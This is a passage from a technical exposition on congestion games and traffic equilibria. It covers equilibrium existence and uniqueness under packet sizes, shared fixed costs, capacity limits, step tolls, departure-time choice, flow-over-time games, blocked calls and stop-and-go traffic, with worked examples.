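When users' options form polymatroids, Harks's bound on the gap between equilibria for two packet sizes also limits how far a packet equilibrium can lie from the equilibrium of users who split freely. The bound requires affine unit costs with positive slopes and a packet size k that divides every cap. With n users and m resources, no load in a packet equilibrium differs from the load under free division by more than

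nm(m + 1)k/2.

For two users and two resources this is 6k, however large the demands. Halving the packets halves the possible error.

The same narrowing occurs with the two farms, although the bound does not apply to them because mains water has a constant price. If the farms can split their demand freely, each pumps 4 units.

| Packet size | What the farms pump in equilibrium | Load on the well |
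|---|---|---|
| 6 | (6, 0), (0, 6) or (6, 6) | 6 or 12 |
| 3 | (3, 3), (6, 3) or (3, 6) | 6 or 9 |
| 2 | (4, 4), (6, 2) or (2, 6) | 8 |
| 1 | (4, 4), (5, 3) or (3, 5) | 8 |

Packets of 6 reproduce the case of farms with a single pipe. In every row, each farm is within one packet of 4, but there are three equilibria, whereas free division gives only one.

Altman and Touati also find several packet equilibria in routing. In their network, suppose one dispatcher controls four connections at A and another controls four at B. The cost per connection on a link carrying n connections is n/4 between A and B and 3n/4 on the final links. If the dispatchers could divide their traffic freely, each would send a third of it by the detour through the other's node. If they must keep connections whole, there is one equilibrium where each sends a quarter by the detour and another where each sends a half. Both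 dispatchers' costs are 12 per cent higher in the second.

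## Congestion costs that jump or fall with use

Even when users can divide their demand freely, costs may not be convex and differentiable. The unit cost may fall as the load grows, jump at a threshold, or be defined only up to a capacity limit. When vehicles queue, the cost depends on when they arrive as well as how many there are.

### Sharing a fixed cost

When users share a resource's fixed rent F in proportion to use, the unit cost F/s falls as the total load s grows. If the others use y units, user i pays F x_i/(x_i + y), which is concave in x_i, as in the earlier example with a rent of 20.

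Suppose two users each divide one unit between two such resources, A and B. If both split evenly, each pays F/2 on each resource, or F in total. Each user's marginal cost is F/2 on both resources, so the first-order conditions hold. But a user who moves its whole unit to A shares A's rent with only the other user's half unit, and pays F × 1/1.5 = 2F/3. The even split is therefore not an equilibrium, because it is each user's most expensive reply to an even split by the other.

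A concave cost is lowest at an end of the user's range, so each user does best to put everything on one resource, the one the other uses more. In the two pure equilibria, both users are on A or both are on B, and each pays F/2. A user who moved any amount to the empty resource would pay the full rent there.

Best responses never involve splitting, so users can be treated as indivisible. Rosenthal's potential then gives a pure equilibrium when all users are the same size. With three or more users of different sizes, there may be no pure equilibrium, because F/s is not one of the cost functions that Harks and Klimm found to guarantee one.

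Uniqueness is still not guaranteed, and one equilibrium may be much worse than another. Suppose two users choose between resources with rents of 10 and 6, and split the rent if they choose the same one. Both can be stuck on the dearer resource at 5 each, because a user who moved alone would pay 6. Sharing the cheaper one is also an equilibrium, and they would pay only 3 each. The potential is 10 + 5 = 15 at the first equilibrium and 6 + 3 = 9 at the second, so a modeller who predicts the equilibrium with the lowest potential would pick the second, but the users need not end up there.

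For small users, the even split is an equilibrium because no household can change the price F/s by switching resources. This equilibrium is unstable because any shift in use makes the busier resource cheaper.

### Capacity limits

Orda and colleagues allow a link's cost to be infinite if it rises to infinity continuously, as the queueing delay 1/(C − s) does. The existence proof and the first-order conditions then carry over, as long as whenever some costs are infinite, at least one user with an infinite cost can make it finite by changing only its own flows.

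A game whose delays become infinite at a finite load can have gridlocked equilibria. Suppose two users each have one unit of work, and three servers each have the delay 1/(1.2 − s) per unit at load s, which is infinite at loads of 1.2 or more. User 1 can split its work between the pair A and B and the single server C, and user 2 between the pair A and C and the single server B. Work run on a pair adds its full amount to the load on both servers. If both users put all their work on their pairs, A has a load of 2 and both costs are infinite. User 1 cannot make its cost finite alone, because user 2 has put a full unit on both A and C, leaving room for less than 0.2 more on each. The same is true of user 2, with B in place of C, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The game also has an equilibrium in which each user puts 0.6 on its single server and 0.4 on its pair and has a cost of 6.

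On parallel links, the extra assumption holds whenever total capacity exceeds total demand. The other users can occupy at most their combined demand, which leaves more room than user i needs. A model can also include an option that never fills up. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) does this for small users who compete for landing slots, charging points or parking spaces. Each group has an outside option, such as not taking part, so nobody chooses an overfull resource in equilibrium.

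Orda and colleagues exclude costs that are finite up to a limit C and infinite beyond it, because the first-order conditions would need extra terms. With such a limit, a splitting user's cost is still convex in its own use, but how much that user may use depends on the others. An equilibrium still exists but need not be unique, as with the two farms that shared a limit of 6 units.

With small users, hard capacity limits can make Wardrop's condition impossible to satisfy. *Computing User Equilibria for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities* (Harks, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two trains, one arriving at 4:30 and the other at 6:00. Each holds one unit of passengers, and two units want to arrive as early as possible. Half of the passengers must take the slower train while the faster one is in use, so no feasible assignment satisfies the condition.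 The usual fix is to compare a used route only with routes that still have room.

Under this weaker condition there can be many equilibria. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier Moses, 2003) gives an example with two groups of 2 units each. Both groups can use a shared road that holds 2 units in total, and each group also has a road of its own. The first group's cost is the same on either road. The second group's cost is 1 on the shared road, and on its own road it equals the load there. In one equilibrium, the first group stays off the shared road, one unit of the second group takes it, and everyone in the second group has a cost of 1. In another, the first group fills the shared road, and everyone in the second group has a cost of 2. The profile halfway between these two is not an equilibrium, because the shared road then has room for half a unit and members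 of the second group could lower their cost by moving there. The set of equilibria is therefore not convex.

Another of their examples shows that the damage can be unlimited. One unit of traffic has two main routes, each made of a narrow road and a wide road. A narrow road holds half a unit and has a cost equal to the traffic on it, while a wide road always costs 1. A free link joins the routes, so drivers can take both narrow roads in turn for ½ + ½ = 1. If half of the drivers do this, both narrow roads are full and everyone else must take a bypass that costs M. The total cost is then (M + 1)/2, which grows without limit as M does. If the drivers split evenly between the two main routes, which is also an equilibrium, the total cost is 3/2.

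Modellers therefore usually choose the equilibria that minimise Beckmann's function within the capacity limits. These form a convex set. Each full road then has a shadow price, the rate at which the minimum would fall if the road could hold slightly more. With these prices added to the unit costs, the solution is an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium without limits, so one can interpret the prices as tolls or queueing time. Correa and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio of the total cost at such an equilibrium to the planner's total cost is the same as in networks without limits, so the bound of 4/3 for linear unit costs still holds.

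Another remedy replaces the limit C with a barrier term, an extra cost μ/(C − s) for a small μ. As μ shrinks, the loads approach a minimiser of Beckmann's function, but the costs may not approach those under the hard limit. Suppose 2 units of traffic choose between a road that costs 1 and holds one unit, and a road that always costs 2. With the hard limit, one unit takes each road and the total cost is 3. With the barrier, drivers use the first road until it also costs 2, so the total is 4 however small μ is. Correa and colleagues cite an empirical finding by Boyce, Janson and Eash in 1981 that travel-time formulas of this kind give unrealistically long times and assign traffic to roundabout routes.

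### Tolls that switch on at a threshold

A step toll makes the unit cost jump. In an example that Correa and colleagues take from Florian and Hearn, 2 units of small users choose between road A, which costs its load, and road B, which costs its load plus a toll of 1 once the load reaches 1. If B carries less than one unit, it is the cheaper road and attracts drivers. If it carries one unit or more, it costs at least 2 while A costs at most 1, and drivers leave, so the game has no equilibrium. If the toll applied only when the load exceeded 1, one unit on each road would be an equilibrium, because both roads would cost 1 and anyone moving to B would set off the toll.

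The second version of the toll is lower semicontinuous, which means that

c(s) ≤ lim inf c(s_k) whenever s_k approaches s.

For a nondecreasing cost, this says that the cost takes its lower value at the point of a jump.

The definition of equilibrium also needs to change. If the second toll stays but road A costs 0.5 more, no division of traffic makes the two roads' costs equal. With one unit on each road, A costs 1.5 and B costs 1, but a driver who moved from A to B would raise B's cost to 2, so nobody wants to move. *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs* (Bernstein and Smith, 1994), a study motivated by step tolls, defines a flow as an equilibrium if no arbitrarily small group of users on one route can lower its cost by switching to another, after accounting for the effect of its own arrival. With continuous costs, this is the same as Wardrop's condition.

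Bernstein and Smith proved that such an equilibrium exists if the link costs are lower semicontinuous, bounded and "regular". Costs are regular if, whenever a very small group moves from route p to route q, the group's cost on q is the current cost of the links that p and q share plus, for each of q's other links, the highest cost that occurs arbitrarily close to the current load.

Harks and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under a weaker version of regularity. They approximate each link cost from below by a rising sequence of continuous costs, each of which has a Wardrop equilibrium. A subsequence of these equilibria and their link costs converges. In the limit, each link's cost lies between its true cost and the highest cost at nearby flows. No route in use therefore costs more than an alternative when the links that are only in the alternative are given their highest costs at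 nearby flows. The regularity condition then implies that the limit is an equilibrium.

The weaker condition is needed because a passenger on a full train can get off, take another train part of the way and reboard the first one, since their place is still free on the last stretch. The original condition treats the train as full on that stretch. The equilibria computed from data on the Hamburg S-Bahn and the Swiss long-distance network had total travel times less than 8 per cent above the minimum.

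*Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (2018) uses Bernstein and Smith's definition and treats directed networks, such as those with one-way streets, as a special case of discontinuous costs.

These definitions do not restore uniqueness. Graf and Harks (2022) explain in *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* that every minimiser of Beckmann's function within the limits is an equilibrium in Bernstein and Smith's sense, but some equilibria are not minimisers. In the two-group example, the first group could leave the shared road without being worse off and let the second group in, but no small group gains by moving alone. Smith's 1984 definition let any part of the users on a route switch together if the resulting flow was feasible. Smith showed that an equilibrium in that sense may not exist when the cost of one road depends on the load of another.

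For splitting users, a step toll breaks own-action convexity as well as continuity, because a convex function cannot jump except at an endpoint. Suppose the well adds a charge of 1 to every unit when the two farms together pump more than 7. Any division of 7 units in which each farm pumps between 2 and 5 is then an equilibrium. For example, when farm 1 pumps 2 and farm 2 pumps 5, farm 1 pays 62, and if it pumped more it would pay at least 63, the cost at 3 units. If the charge began when the load reached 7, there would be no equilibrium, because the farms would want to get as close to 7 as possible without reaching it. Reny's condition for games with jumps does not apply, since it requires quasi-convex costs. When farm 2 pumps 3.5, for instance, farm 1's cost falls until it pumps 3.5, jumps up, and then falls again.

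### Departure times and flows over time

William Vickrey's 1969 bottleneck model describes a road that lets through a limited number of vehicles per minute. When vehicles arrive faster than that, a queue forms. Travellers choose when to depart, weighing time in the queue against reaching work too early or too late.

*Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026) proves that there is exactly one equilibrium when each traveller has a negligible effect on congestion and the travellers' penalties for earliness and lateness vary continuously and strictly monotonically across the population. This holds even if the queue has kinks where it starts, peaks and ends.

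On an ordinary road, a user who splits its traffic spreads it out because its own units slow one another down. A large user scheduling a fleet through an unbroken queue lacks this reason. The later of any two vehicles in the fleet waits for the earlier one, so the total delay they cause one another is the same however the fleet times them. *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Bottleneck Model* (2016) shows that the game may have no pure equilibrium. If it has one, identical fleets may have appreciably different costs. There can also be many equilibria without any queue, in which departures begin earlier or later than a planner would choose. Even so, the fleets achieve much, and possibly all, of the savings that central control or a time-varying toll would bring. An equilibrium with a queue can exist if preferred arrival times vary enough within a fleet.

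An equilibrium may not exist with only two links when users choose routes instead of departure times. In *Atomic Splittable Flow Over Time Games*, Adamik and Sering (2022) consider players who each try to deliver as much as possible before a deadline. In their example, two players each send out 4 units a minute over two identical links. Each link lets through 2 units a minute, and travel takes 1 minute after any queue. The game ends after 21 minutes, so each link can deliver 40 units in time. Each player fixes its plan in advance, without seeing the queues.

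Suppose player 2 divides its flow evenly between the two links throughout. If player 1 does the same, each delivers 40 units. But player 1 can send everything to link 2 for the first 6⅔ minutes. By then link 2 has taken in the 40 units it can deliver in time, and player 1 switches to link 1. Player 2 keeps sending half of its flow through link 2, and that flow will arrive too late. Player 1 delivers 44.4 units and player 2 delivers 35.6.

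Player 1 does equally well if it starts with link 1 and then switches to link 2. The even plan, which averages these two plans, delivers less than either, so the payoff is not quasi-concave in the player's own plan.

Adamik and Sering prove that a player can get more than half of the total against any plan when the two players have equal supply rates that exceed the capacity of each of two identical links. The player first copies its opponent's plan with the links swapped, which yields exactly half. It then shifts a little early flow from one link to the other, so that one link closes to on-time traffic slightly sooner and the other slightly later. Between those two times, it sends everything to the link that is still open and ends up with more than half. Both players cannot have more than half, so no pair of plans is an equilibrium.

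An equilibrium exists again on parallel links if players' plans may depend on the current queues, and the players together then deliver as much as a planner could. The model must exclude some plans, such as "use link 1 only while it has no queue". If link 1 is narrow, using it creates a queue at once and avoiding it removes the queue, so the plan does not determine any flow. Adamik and Sering leave open whether an equilibrium exists in general networks.

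Capacity limits can also make the set of permitted flows non-convex when the model includes time. In an example from Graf and Harks, traffic sets out at rate 2 for two units of time and reaches a shared road by either of two feeder roads, whose delays grow with the number of vehicles on them. If everyone takes the same feeder, traffic reaches the shared road at rate 1 from time 2 to time 6. If half take each feeder, both feeders are less crowded and traffic arrives at a combined rate of 4/3, so the shared road reaches its limit of 2 units by time 3.5 and then exceeds it. Each of the two plans that send everyone by a single feeder is feasible, but their average is not.

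This refutes a 2011 existence proof by Zhong, Sumalee, Friesz and Lam, which relied on convexity. Graf and Harks instead define equilibrium by the moves available to small groups of users. They prove that an equilibrium exists under two versions of this definition by replacing the limits with penalties, and show that the same method can fail for Bernstein and Smith's version.

### Blocked calls and stop-and-go traffic

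In a loss network, such as a telephone system, nobody queues. A call that finds every circuit busy is lost, and a user's cost is the traffic it loses, x_i times the probability of blocking. For a link with C circuits, Agner Erlang's formula gives this probability as

(s^C/C!) / (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^C/C!).

With one circuit, the blocking probability is s/(1 + s), the saturating cost that passes the convexity test. It also meets the curvature limit for any number of users, so the equilibrium is unique. With more circuits, a user's total cost is still convex in their own traffic, but at low loads the blocking probability grows like s^C, so the curvature ratio ρ starts at C − 1. With eight or more circuits, ρ exceeds 6, the limit for two users, and a unique equilibrium is no longer guaranteed in a general network. Orda and colleagues mention an earlier proof that an equilibrium exists and is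 unique for two parallel servers and two users, one of whom minimises average delay and the other the probability of blocking.

When calls need several links, one user's traffic can help another. Suppose user 1 offers one unit of calls that need link A and then link B, user 2 offers one unit that needs only B, and each link has one circuit. If calls reach B at random, A blocks half of user 1's calls, the load on B is 1.5, and B blocks 60 per cent of user 2's calls. If user 3 then offers 2 units to A, A blocks three quarters of user 1's calls, the load on B drops to 1.25, and B blocks 56 per cent of user 2's calls. The cost of using B therefore depends on the traffic at A as well as the traffic that users send towards B. Tests that treat each resource separately do not apply, and one has to solve for all the blocking probabilities together.

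Stop-and-go traffic breaks the link between cost and flow more thoroughly. For example, speed on a 10-kilometre road might fall linearly with density, from 60 km/h when the road is empty to zero at 120 cars per kilometre. Flow is density times speed.

| Cars per km | Speed (km/h) | Cars per hour | Minutes for 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 1,350 | 13.3 |
| 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 20 |
| 90 | 15 | 1,350 | 40 |

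At a flow of 1,350 cars an hour, a trip can take 13 minutes or 40, so travel time is not a function of flow. On the crowded half of the curve, travel time falls as flow rises. Beckmann's function and the variational inequality require a single cost for each load, so neither is well defined here. The standard road formulas avoid the problem by assigning a finite time to any flow, even one above capacity, but Correa and colleagues report the objection that times above capacity have no real meaning.

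Measuring the load by the number of cars on the road removes the ambiguity. At k cars per kilometre the journey takes 10/(1 − k/120) minutes, which is increasing and convex in k and has the same form as the queueing delay. But the number of cars on the road depends on how long each one stays there, so the model has to follow traffic over time. The Lighthill–Whitham–Richards model does so by treating traffic as a fluid. According to Graf and Harks, models of this type have an equilibrium of small users if delays are bounded and vary continuously, in a suitably strong sense, with the rates at which traffic sets out. Delays can be unbounded when a queue spills back onto the roads behind it, because this can end in gridlock, where the delay is infinite. They note that their approach may still work if every traveller can avoid the gridlock at a bounded cost, for example by staying at home.
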